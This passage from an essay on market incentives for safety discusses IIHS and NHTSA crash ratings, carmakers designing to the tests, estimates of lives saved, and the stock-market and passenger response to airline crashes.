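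More surprisingly, the Patriot's sales fell by only 2%, or seven cars. Just 5% of Jeep dealers had heard a customer express second thoughts about a Jeep because of crash tests. 38% of Jeep dealers knew about the Patriot's poor grade, whereas 93% of Subaru dealers knew about the Forester's good one. Companies advertise their good grades and keep quiet about the bad ones, so buyers mostly hear about the good ones. A carmaker with a poor grade may still lose customers to a rival that advertises a good one, but it needn't expect customers in its own showrooms to leave because of the grade.

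Buyers also seem to use very little of the available information. Liu and colleagues find that people respond to the badge and not to the more detailed grades behind it. Yet cars with a badge vary widely in safety, and the safest have about half the predicted driver death rate of the average car without one. The researchers simulated what would happen if IIHS instead published a single continuous score, using its existing crash-test measurements weighted by how well they predict driver deaths. Some cars with badges would lose as much as half their sales, and driver deaths would fall by 7.4% as people moved to safer models, or by 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices. If IIHS kept a simple badge and gave it to the same share of cars as now, but chose the cars with the best scores, deaths would fall by 3.8%. The estimates for the continuous score assume that it would influence buyers as strongly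 as a badge does, which is doubtful, because a badge is easier to notice and to advertise.

### How quickly carmakers improved their grades

Carmakers began to respond before IIHS published any grades. IIHS had announced the 1995 programme in advance, and *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a paper given at a health economics conference, reports that carmakers substantially redesigned many more models than usual that year. Among models designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the test than older ones, but results improved steadily among those designed afterwards. If general technical progress had caused this, one would expect some improvement before 1995 as well.

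The same thing happened with each later test. The figures below come from Schumacher and colleagues, Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), and two IIHS articles, *Small overlap gap* (2016) and *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

| IIHS test | Start | What happens | Early results | Later results |
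|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995 | 40% of the front hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph | No trend towards better results in designs from before 1995 | Most models good by the mid-2000s |
| Side | 2003 | A 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the car at 31 mph | 17% good | Over half good in 2007, all in 2010 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | For a good grade, the roof must withstand four times the car's weight | Not reported | Virtually all good by 2022, when IIHS retired the test |
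| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 25% of the front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph | About 10% good, 40% poor | Virtually all good by 2023 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | The same crash on the other side | 1 of 7 small SUVs good in a 2016 trial | Virtually all good by 2023 |

This is fast for the car industry, where a model gets a major redesign only about every five years. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of newly redesigned models gained a badge they had lacked the year before, compared with 3% of unchanged models. Matthews (2019), in *Automakers Swift on Safety, But Barriers Remain*, cites an insurance industry analysis in which the share of good grades rose three times as fast on the 2012 test as on the 1995 one. That comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because the older test's average includes many years when nearly every model already had the top grade.

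The cars on the road change much more slowly. According to Matthews, only 64% of all vehicles in the United States had a good moderate-overlap grade 23 years after the test began, and 14% had a good small-overlap grade six years after that test began.

Regulation may explain some of these improvements. Carmakers passed the side test largely by installing side airbags, which they had jointly promised to do to protect people in cars hit by SUVs. NHTSA also proposed a tougher side-impact standard in 2004 and made it final in 2007. Carmakers were well ahead of its deadline for full compliance, the 2015 model year, since every vehicle that IIHS tested in 2010 already had a good grade. But they knew the rule was coming, and a company that had to redesign its doors to comply had a reason to do it early and get the good grade too.

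The small-overlap test is better evidence for the market argument because no rule required carmakers to respond to it, whereas the 1984 rule had obliged them to install either airbags or automatic belts. IIHS noted in 2016 that no other organisation ran the test. By then 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good grade afterwards.

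Ratings have also had an effect in countries with few safety requirements. The Chevrolet Onix, a best-seller in Latin America, went from zero stars to five in Latin NCAP's ratings in less than a decade, according to the Motherboard article.

### Do better grades mean fewer deaths?

Cars with better crash-test grades also seem to protect drivers better in real head-on crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared the drivers in fatal two-vehicle collisions. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were about 74% lower for drivers of cars with a good grade than for drivers of cars with a poor one. The confidence interval was 28% to 91%, so the benefit is fairly certain but its size isn't. In collisions of any kind between similar vehicles, the difference was only 34% and was not statistically significant.

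For the side test, Teoh and Lund divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the number involved in them. They included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, to test whether the grade captured anything beyond the airbag. After they adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, drivers of vehicles with a good grade were still 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. An acceptable grade was associated with a 64% lower risk than a poor one, and a marginal grade with a 49% lower risk. Most of the benefit came from getting rid of the worst designs. Moving from acceptable to good, the step that a carmaker can advertise, reduced the remaining risk by only about a sixth.

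The effect of the small-overlap test looks much weaker. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of vehicles with a good grade were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The reduction was 11% for acceptable and 5% for marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. But federal crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include all frontal crashes. An earlier IIHS study had found that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly hurt drivers of cars with good moderate-overlap grades. If they also make up a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and the grade makes no difference in other frontal crashes, then a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of nearly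 half in small-overlap crashes.

All of these authors worked for IIHS, which puts the number of lives saved by its crash tests at about 48,000 from 1999 to 2024. A more general problem is that careful drivers may choose safer cars. Liu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by comparing cars that performed almost identically in the laboratory but fell on either side of the line for a badge. Drivers of cars with a badge were about 22% less likely to die for reasons that had to do with the driver and not the car. Some of that 22% comes from having fewer crashes, which doesn't affect studies that count deaths per crash. Still, a bias of this kind could account for much of a 12% difference, though not for a 70% difference.

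*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* offers some independent support. In head-on collisions that killed at least one driver, the risk of death showed no trend among cars designed before 1995, then fell with each later design year, in line with the improvement in laboratory results. The paper credits the testing programme with a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, a fifth of the total fall.

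### Designing to the test

When IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012, nearly every new car had a good rating in the moderate-overlap test. The two tests differ only in how much of the car's front hits the barrier and how stiff the barrier is. Yet of the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars in the first round, only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and only the Infiniti G was rated acceptable (Claims Journal, 2012). The BMW 3 Series was rated marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor.

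Small-overlap crashes are dangerous because the barrier misses the main energy-absorbing beams at the front of the car, and the wheel and suspension can be pushed back into the driver's footwell. Engineers had known about such crashes for years. Luu argues in *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?* that a new test is the best way to tell whether carmakers have been working on safety or on their scores, because they haven't had time to prepare for it. He concludes that, of the dozen makes he examined, only Volvo had taken small-overlap crashes seriously before IIHS began publishing grades for them. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that Volvo had run similar tests of its own since the late 1980s.

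The carmakers' response to the new test supports Luu's view. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side at first, since every car has a driver. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good grades on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good grade. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor because the crash pushed its structure 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see differences between the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical but would have been rated only marginal, so some buyers attracted by its 2013 grade were getting much less protection for their front passenger.

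IIHS admitted that it was partly to blame. It had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. That was reasonable because passenger seats are often empty, but more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and IIHS had no grade that showed buyers the difference between the two sides. Luu credits Mercedes, BMW and Tesla with strengthening both sides anyway after 2012, before anyone graded the passenger's side.

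IIHS started grading passenger-side protection in 2017. The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications* reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good, a far better result than for the SUVs a year earlier. But Liu and colleagues calculate that all the vehicles with a passenger-side grade in 2017 averaged 2.3 on that side, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), compared with 3.4 on the driver's side.

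Liu and colleagues also found carmakers aiming at the cut-offs. In the side test, many cars only just met the thresholds for rib compression and the position of the door pillar, and this bunching was stronger around the top grade in 2015 than in 2005. The ratings give no credit for improvement beyond the top grade's threshold. In their analysis of deaths, cars became safer over the years, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for the measurements from the moderate-overlap and side tests. They found no sign that cars had become better at protecting people in ways those two tests missed. This may be because the tests cover nearly everything that matters, or because carmakers improved only what was measured.

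Some evidence points the other way. Teoh and Lund found that people in vehicles with good side-crash ratings also died less often in other types of crash, which could be because a stronger cabin helps in any collision. Death statistics also don't show a clear benefit from Volvo's broader testing. Luu notes that Volvo's models ranked among the best in their class in one IIHS report, average in the next and among the worst in the one after that, though there are so few deaths per model that chance could explain these changes.

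Designing to a test is harder when several organisations run it. IIHS also repeated the older moderate-overlap crash on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Its engineers attributed this to carmakers selling the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers hit the other side of the car. Cars can be much less safe where nobody tests them. Luu points to a crash between two versions of the Nissan NP300 pickup, a stronger one built for Europe and a cheaper, weaker one built for Africa, where crash ratings arrived only recently.

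### When almost every car has five stars

NHTSA crash-tested 353 vehicles for the 2020 model year. According to the Motherboard article, 73% of them got five stars, and all the rest except the Ford Transit van got four. Buyers again had good reason to think that all cars were equally safe, as Gillis had found they did in 1980. Claybrook, who had started the programme, told Motherboard that the differences between cars were still real but that "the standard is so low that all cars comply".

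If every car now survives a crash that most cars failed in 1980, the programme did what Claybrook wanted. But a rating that every car passes can't help buyers choose, and carmakers gain nothing by improving on it. NHTSA had last made its tests harder in 2011. It asked for comments on an overhaul in 2013, proposed one in 2015 to take effect in 2018, received more than 300 comments, and had still not acted when the article appeared in early 2021. By then Euro NCAP ran 21 tests to NHTSA's five. Euro NCAP's tests covered child seats, rear passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Of the cars sold in Europe, 7% had three stars or fewer.

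The usual reply to the complaint about inflated scores is that good testers keep adding tests, as IIHS has done. It retired the roof test once nearly every vehicle passed, introduced harder side and moderate-overlap tests, and tightened the requirements for its award in four of the years Duong and Scott studied. Only about a third of the vehicles in Liu and colleagues' data had a badge. IIHS can move faster than NHTSA because it doesn't have to go through federal rulemaking. Its money comes from insurers, who pay less when fewer people get hurt. Rivalry between carmakers therefore improved safety only to the extent that an outside body with its own reasons to care about injuries kept looking for weaknesses the companies had left alone.

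IIHS took 17 years after its first frontal test to introduce the small-overlap test, and longer still to put a dummy in the back seat for a frontal crash, which no American tester had done before. In *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*, IIHS explains that carmakers had added airbags and better seat belts in the front but seldom in the rear. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onwards, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front.

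## Lives saved by rules and lives saved by ratings

NHTSA and IIHS have both estimated how many lives safer cars have saved, and NHTSA's yearly figure is much larger. According to Schumacher and colleagues, a 2024 report for NHTSA by Charles Kahane and James Simons found that vehicle safety technology saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone, about half of them through seat belts. Schumacher and colleagues credit IIHS's ratings with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, an average of fewer than 1,900 a year. For comparison, NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

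NHTSA's figure is more than twenty times the one for ratings, but it isn't a count of lives saved by rules, and the two organisations compare today's cars with very different alternatives.

### How NHTSA counts

NHTSA estimates lives saved by starting from actual deaths and calculating how many more people would have died without each safety technology. In Kahane's example, 381 drivers wearing seat belts die in frontal collisions in 1999 cars with airbags. Studies of crash records had found that airbags prevent about 25% of such deaths, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Seat belts prevent 42%, so without belts either, the total would have been 879. Steering columns that absorb energy in a crash prevent 12%, so with the rigid columns of 1960 it would have been 1,000. Together, the three technologies saved 619 lives. Kahane repeated this calculation for every death of a car or light-truck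 occupant in the federal records, accounting for each technology the vehicle had, and estimated that the technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

The baseline is therefore a 1950s car in which nobody wears a belt. Of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012, Kahane attributes 15,485 to belts, 2,930 to frontal airbags and 2,407 to the steering columns, which date from the 1960s.

The number of lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because new state laws made people fasten seat belts that had been in their cars for years. Crash ratings did not contribute to the increase. The federal government encouraged these laws indirectly, since its 1984 rule on airbags and automatic belts would have lapsed if enough states had passed them.

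Kahane also counts devices that carmakers installed before any standard required them, and some that no standard required, such as pretensioners, which tighten a belt at the start of a crash. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, tried to separate the lives saved by standards from those saved by voluntary installation. For each standard, they looked up the share of new vehicles that already had the device just before NHTSA proposed the rule, and assumed that this share would never have changed without the rule. If 30% of new cars had the device then and all of them have it now, the first 30% counts as voluntary and the other 70% as the result of the rule. By this method, federal standards saved 552,174 of the more than 860,000 lives that safety technology saved from 1968 to 2019, or 64%. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years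 of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

The 64% could be too high, because carmakers would probably have gone on adding some devices without a rule, as they did with antilock brakes. It could also be too low, because the method may count too much equipment as voluntary. Carmakers sometimes install equipment early because they expect a rule, and Simons and colleagues acknowledge that some early equipment may not have met the eventual standard. The method also counts front lap belts as voluntary if they were in cars before the first federal proposal, although state laws had already required them by then.

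### How IIHS counts

Schumacher and colleagues estimate how many more people would have died each year if the share of cars with a good grade had stayed where it was when each test began. Their formula is:

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

D is the number of people who died that year in the kind of crash the test imitates. G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good grade, and G₀ is that share at the start. E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in cars with a good grade than in other rated cars. If 50 people die per million well-graded cars and 100 per million others, E is 0.5.

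Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year, E is 0.5, and the share of good cars has risen from 20% to 80%. The top of the formula is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 300. The bottom is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.6. Dividing gives 500 lives saved, so 1,500 people would have died if the share had stayed at 20%.

The answer depends heavily on E. If half of the difference in death rates is due to safer drivers choosing better-rated cars, the true E is 0.25, and the same calculation gives only 188 lives. IIHS did not adjust E for the driver's age or sex or for the vehicle's weight. It notes that its values are mostly close to those of earlier studies that made these adjustments, but those studies could not fully account for how carefully people drive either.

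The seat belt figures raise another doubt. The original 1995 frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved, and more than two-thirds of those people weren't wearing belts, although the dummy in the test does. A good grade seems to cut deaths by 44% among unbelted people but by only 19% among belted ones. A stronger cabin may well help people without belts, but part of the gap probably comes from how IIHS calculates death rates. It divides deaths by registered vehicles, and registrations don't show who wears a belt. IIHS also found that people in lower-rated cars wear belts less often. If 20% of them ride unbelted, compared with 10% in good-rated cars, there will be twice as many unbelted deaths per lower-rated car even if the cars are equally safe. The same problem makes the benefit for belted people look too small, so the total may be more accurate than the separate figures for belted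 and unbelted people.

IIHS tried to exclude the effects of federal rules. It counted only vehicles with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year, only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. Using other cut-off dates changed the total by less than 10%. IIHS compares modern cars that have good grades with modern cars that don't, whereas NHTSA compares modern cars with cars from the 1950s, so the ratio between the two totals means very little. Subtracting the IIHS total from NHTSA's doesn't show what rules achieved either, because NHTSA does not separately credit any crash-test programme except the early years of its own, and so leaves out much of the benefit of the stronger cabins that IIHS encouraged.

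### Do people drive less carefully in safer cars?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that federal safety standards had saved no lives overall. Drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one, so they may drive faster or pay less attention. Peltzman fitted a model to accident data from 1947 to 1965 and used it to predict what later death rates would have been without the standards. The actual rates were about the same. His data over time also suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

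Later research mostly found a much smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that riskier driving offset some of the benefit, but the direct protection was far larger. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they adopted belt laws. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

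The effect may be stronger for devices that drivers can feel working. In a study of Munich taxis, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. Kahane's list of life-saving car technologies does not include antilock brakes.

Kahane's figures also make it unlikely that drivers cancelled out all the gains. He split the risk of death per mile into two indexes, one for vehicle safety technology and one for everything else, including how people drive, and set each to 100 in the starting year. Between 1983 and 2012 the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44. If drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit, the other index would have roughly doubled, unless something else had held it down, but it fell from 51 to 43. Better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving could be hiding a partial offset, and the figures cover only people inside cars and light trucks. Any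 offset would also reduce the benefit of a good crash rating, so Peltzman's argument doesn't favour ratings over rules.

### Which came first

Another way to divide the credit is to look at the order of events for each technology.

| Technology | First use or rating | Federal rule | Deadline for all new vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | On sale from 1995 | Proposed 2006, final 2007 | 2012 model year |
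| Side airbags | On sale from the mid-1990s, IIHS side test from 2003 | Proposed 2004, final 2007 | 2015 model year |
| Stronger roofs | IIHS roof test from 2009 | Proposed 2005, final 2009 | 2016 |
| Automatic emergency braking | IIHS ratings from 2013, industry promise in 2016 | Proposed 2023, final 2024 | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |

Electronic stability control began as a voluntary feature. It detects when a car is about to lose its grip and brakes individual wheels to keep the car on course. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995 on an expensive model. Two years later a Swedish magazine tipped over the new Mercedes A-Class in a swerving test, and the company made stability control standard on that small car.

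In the United States, according to Simons and colleagues, 12.5% of new cars had electronic stability control in 2004 and 20.2% in 2007. Among new light trucks, which include SUVs, the share rose from 16.8% to 49.4%. SUVs had a reputation for rolling over, and NHTSA had published rollover ratings since the 2001 model year, so SUV buyers had more reason to want it. NHTSA proposed its rule in September 2006, when the 2007 models were already in production, so under the agency's method, installation in about a fifth of new cars and half of new light trucks counts as voluntary. Without the rule these shares would surely have kept rising, but most new cars still lacked the device. It saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about one in five vehicles on the road had it.

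NHTSA and IIHS both claim credit for some of the same lives saved by side airbags. The share of new cars with side airbags for the chest rose from 23% in 2004 to 57% in 2007 and 100% in 2012. NHTSA assumes that the voluntary share would have stayed at its 2004 level and credits the rule with every later increase, including airbags that carmakers installed before the rule was final. IIHS excludes vehicles without side airbags only from the 2008 model year onward, so its estimate for earlier models includes some of the benefit of having the airbags at all. Nobody can say how many of these airbags carmakers would have installed if there had been only the rating, only the rule or only their own joint promise.

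Credit for stronger roofs is easier to divide between the rule and the rating. The new federal standard required a roof to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, while a good grade from IIHS required four. Carmakers had known since 2005 that a tougher rule was coming, so the rule may explain much of the improvement up to three, but only the rating gave them a reason to reach four. Schumacher and colleagues describe the rule inconsistently, in one place as similar to what a good grade needed and in another as equivalent to a low marginal grade, which fits the numbers better. They credit the roof test with saving only 1,432 lives, 3% of the IIHS total.

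### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard on nearly all their new American vehicles by 2022. NHTSA said this would be three years faster than writing a rule. By the end of 2023, each of the 20 had installed it on at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. That was almost six years before the deadline in the federal rule.

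But the carmakers had promised a fairly weak system. It qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a minimum performance standard, and the agency issued its rule in 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the rule requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 for a pedestrian. The system must detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight.

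Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. IIHS's president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that IIHS had asked for the darkness requirement after finding that existing systems performed poorly in those conditions. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

NHTSA usually counts equipment installed before a rule becomes final as voluntary, unless it knows the equipment would fail the final standard. Nearly every new car had automatic emergency braking when the rule became final, but because of that exclusion the voluntary share could be anywhere from almost all to close to zero. The industry's promise to install the device spread it quickly but left its quality largely to each company. The promise was also an agreement among rivals, made with a regulator that could have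 written a rule instead, so it is weak evidence of what customers demanded.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The group also says that cars designed to comply would brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, with another year for small ones. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the change final, although some headlines, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, present the delay as settled.

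NHTSA's administrator said automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The test results are consistent with both the industry's claim that the standard is too hard and the claim that carmakers won't perfect something buyers can't check. A shopper can see that a car has automatic braking, but not whether it would stop for a pedestrian at night.

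A rating could show buyers how well a car brakes automatically for pedestrians. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian braking to its New Car Assessment Program from the 2026 model year and to toughen the existing braking tests. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the agency then postponed the changes by a year at the carmakers' request.

### Ratings in countries with weaker rules

American carmakers have always known that a rule might follow a rating, so countries where crash ratings came before strict rules give better evidence of what ratings can do alone.

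India had no compulsory frontal crash test for cars in January 2014, when Global NCAP, a British charity that tests cars in developing markets, published results for five small cars sold there. All five were tested without airbags and got zero stars for protecting adults. Volkswagen responded by withdrawing the version of its Polo without airbags. The version with two airbags got four stars. In May 2016, however, Global NCAP published results for five different models, and all of them also got zero stars. Other cars may have improved, but more than two years of bad publicity had clearly not made basic protection normal.

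India began to require crash tests for new models in October 2017 and for all new cars two years later. In December 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first Indian-made car to get five stars from Global NCAP. The rule can't fully explain that rating, because its frontal test runs at 56 kilometres per hour and Global NCAP's at 64, and a car can pass the first but do badly in the second. Tata and its rival Mahindra saw high ratings as an advantage and advertised them heavily. Some Indian buyers evidently reward safety, but Maruti Suzuki remained by far the biggest seller for a decade without a five-star car, while several of its popular models had one star or none. It got its first five-star rating in 2024, a year after the Indian government started its own rating programme.

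In Mexico, Nissan kept selling the Tsuru, a cheap car based on an early-1990s design, after Latin NCAP gave it zero stars in 2013. In October 2016 the testers arranged to crash one into a newer Nissan sold in the United States. Shortly before they published the result, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru the following year. Mexico had also issued tougher safety rules a few months earlier, so the decision can't be credited to the rating alone.

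The Chevrolet Onix is a better example of ratings improving safety without a rule. It was Brazil's best-selling car when it got zero stars in 2017, after Latin NCAP had added a side-impact test that Brazilian law did not yet require. General Motors reinforced the car, which got three stars the next year, and the redesigned version got five in 2019. The Onix stayed at the top of the Brazilian sales charts throughout, so GM was probably responding to embarrassment or to the fear of losing customers later.

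## What an accident costs an airline or an aircraft maker

Airlines have no equivalent of the crash ratings given to cars, so a crash may be the first thing passengers learn about an airline's safety. If market discipline works in aviation, the airline should then lose customers, and its shares should fall as investors anticipate that loss. Economists have looked for both effects since the early 1980s.

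### How an event study works

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make. An unusual fall after a crash therefore gives an estimate of how much they think the crash will cost. Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines*, set out the usual steps. The researcher first fixes the event day, which is the day of the crash or, if the stock exchange was closed, the next trading day. Share prices from before the crash then show how the airline's shares normally move with the market:

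expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, leaving the part that the market's movement can't explain.

Suppose an airline has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the market falls 0.5% on the day after a crash. The airline's shares should fall 0.6%. If they fall 2%, the abnormal return is −1.4%, so a company worth $1 billion has lost $14 million in market value because of the news.

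The abnormal return after a single crash is weak evidence of the crash's effect, because a poor earnings report or a jump in fuel prices can move the share price on the same day. Averaging over many crashes removes most of these coincidences, but it can't separate the reasons for the fall. Investors may expect lost passengers, higher insurance premiums, lawsuits or expensive orders from the regulator, and only the loss of passengers involves customers punishing the airline.

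### What airlines lose

The best-known results come from *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988), which covers 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of this research, reports that in the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of about 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over the first two. The average loss was $12 million in 1990 dollars.

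To test whether investors care who was to blame, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 accidents into 34 that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, shares fell 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. After the others, shares fell about half as much, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that investors penalize only airlines that are at fault. Rose is more cautious, because a statistical test could not rule out that investors reacted to both groups the same way. Investigators also take months or years to establish a cause, so investors who sell in the first two days are relying on early reports.

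Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to passengers, so most of the fall in share value must reflect future losses rather than the cost of the crash itself. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that the extra liability premiums in the five years after an at-fault crash add up to about 90% of one year's premium before the crash, an average of 18% a year. Together with higher premiums for insuring the aircraft, this costs the airline about $10 million, which explains between a third and a half of the fall. However, Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, observe that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record rather than the individual airline's. If so, an airline that invests in safety gets only a small part of the saving, even if insurers charge it more after a crash.

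Airlines lost few passengers after accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman found virtually no loss of demand after accidents between 1960 and 1977, when the government still regulated fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation, they estimated that the airline lost a total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic per accident, mostly in the first two months. That estimate was barely statistically significant, so the true loss could be close to zero.

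The estimated loss of traffic is also hard to reconcile with the share prices. Rose notes that it implies an average of over $100 million in lost revenue, about eight times the fall in share value, and an airline saves little by flying with empty seats. Moses and Savage cite the same research but give lower figures, $40 million in lost demand and $4.5 million in share value, probably because they use an earlier year's dollars. The proportion is similar. The accidents that cost the most revenue also did not cause the largest falls in share price.

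Rivals seem to have gained little. After the eight largest accidents, demand for other airlines may have risen by 1% for a month, but their share prices didn't move. Taken literally, this means that most people who avoided the airline that had the accident stayed at home, which Rose doubts. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reports that Bosch and colleagues later found evidence in share prices that some passengers do switch to competitors.

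An airline can fill its seats after a crash by cutting fares, so traffic figures can hide a loss. In *Post-crash airline pricing*, Zotova (2017) found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' after Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, but only in the months right after the crash.

In Taiwan, Wong and Yeh also found that accidents reduced an airline's traffic only temporarily. But people also avoided the area where planes had crashed. Lirn and Sheu (2009) describe three airliner accidents near Makung, the main airport of the Penghu islands. The crashes badly hurt tourism in Makung, even though two of the flights were bound for Hong Kong.

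### Comparing the airline's loss with the social cost

Borenstein and Zimmerman described the fall in an airline's share value after an accident as quite small relative to the accident's total social cost. If a crash kills 100 people and preventing one death is worth $3 million in 1990 dollars, the deaths alone cost society $300 million.

| Measure of the airline's loss | Amount (1990 dollars) | Share of the $300 million |
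|---|---|---|
| Average fall in share value | $12 million | 4% |
| Two-day fall after a pilot-error crash | $31 million | 10% |
| Estimated lost revenue after deregulation | $100 million | 33% |

If each life is valued at $1 million, the average shareholder loss of $12 million is 12% of the value of the lives lost in a crash that kills 100 people. At $10 million per life, it is just over 1%. The average includes accidents that killed far fewer than 100 people, so a crash that kills 100 probably costs shareholders more than $12 million.

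Suppose the airline could buy equipment that lowers its chance of such a crash each year by one percentage point. This would be worth $3 million a year to society but only $120,000 to the shareholders. If the equipment costs $1 million a year, an airline that cared only about its share price wouldn't buy it. Insurers would have a reason to pay for it, since they compensate the families and replace the aircraft. But they can encourage the airline to buy it only by offering lower premiums in return, which is difficult if premiums follow the whole industry's record.

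A small penalty after a crash doesn't prove that reputation is a weak incentive, though. Rose points out that even a careful airline will occasionally have an accident, so passengers may learn little from one crash. Suppose they believe that one airline in ten is careless, and that careless airlines crash three times as often as careful ones. After a crash, the chance that the airline is careless rises from 10% to 25%. The expected risk on its next flight rises by only a quarter, from a very low level, so most passengers could sensibly keep flying with it.

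On this view, passengers would abandon an airline they knew to be careless, and the threat of losing them keeps most airlines careful. But passengers would react just as weakly to a crash if they ignored safety records. Rose concludes that the studies can't distinguish between these explanations. An airline with a known record of carelessness should therefore be a better test.

### ValuJet and Malaysia Airlines

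ValuJet was a low-fare airline based in Atlanta that grew quickly by flying old aircraft. One of them caught fire in 1995. FlightGlobal reported that fewer than two dozen passengers changed their reservations the next day, and that the airline filled 93% of its seats on the Friday of the Independence Day weekend. Its share price had risen fivefold since it went public.

On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. On the first trading day after the crash, shares in Delta, which competed with ValuJet in Atlanta, rose about 4%, while United and American each rose about 3% (Los Angeles Times, *Investor Jitters Bring ValuJet Stock Down*). Two other start-up airlines, Frontier and Western Pacific, fell 9% and 4.5%. An event study, *Touched by tragedy* (Nethercutt and Pruitt, 1997), also found immense losses for ValuJet's shareholders,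 large losses for other low-cost airlines and gains for the major ones. Investors apparently expected the crash to hurt all new low-cost airlines, whether or not they were careless.

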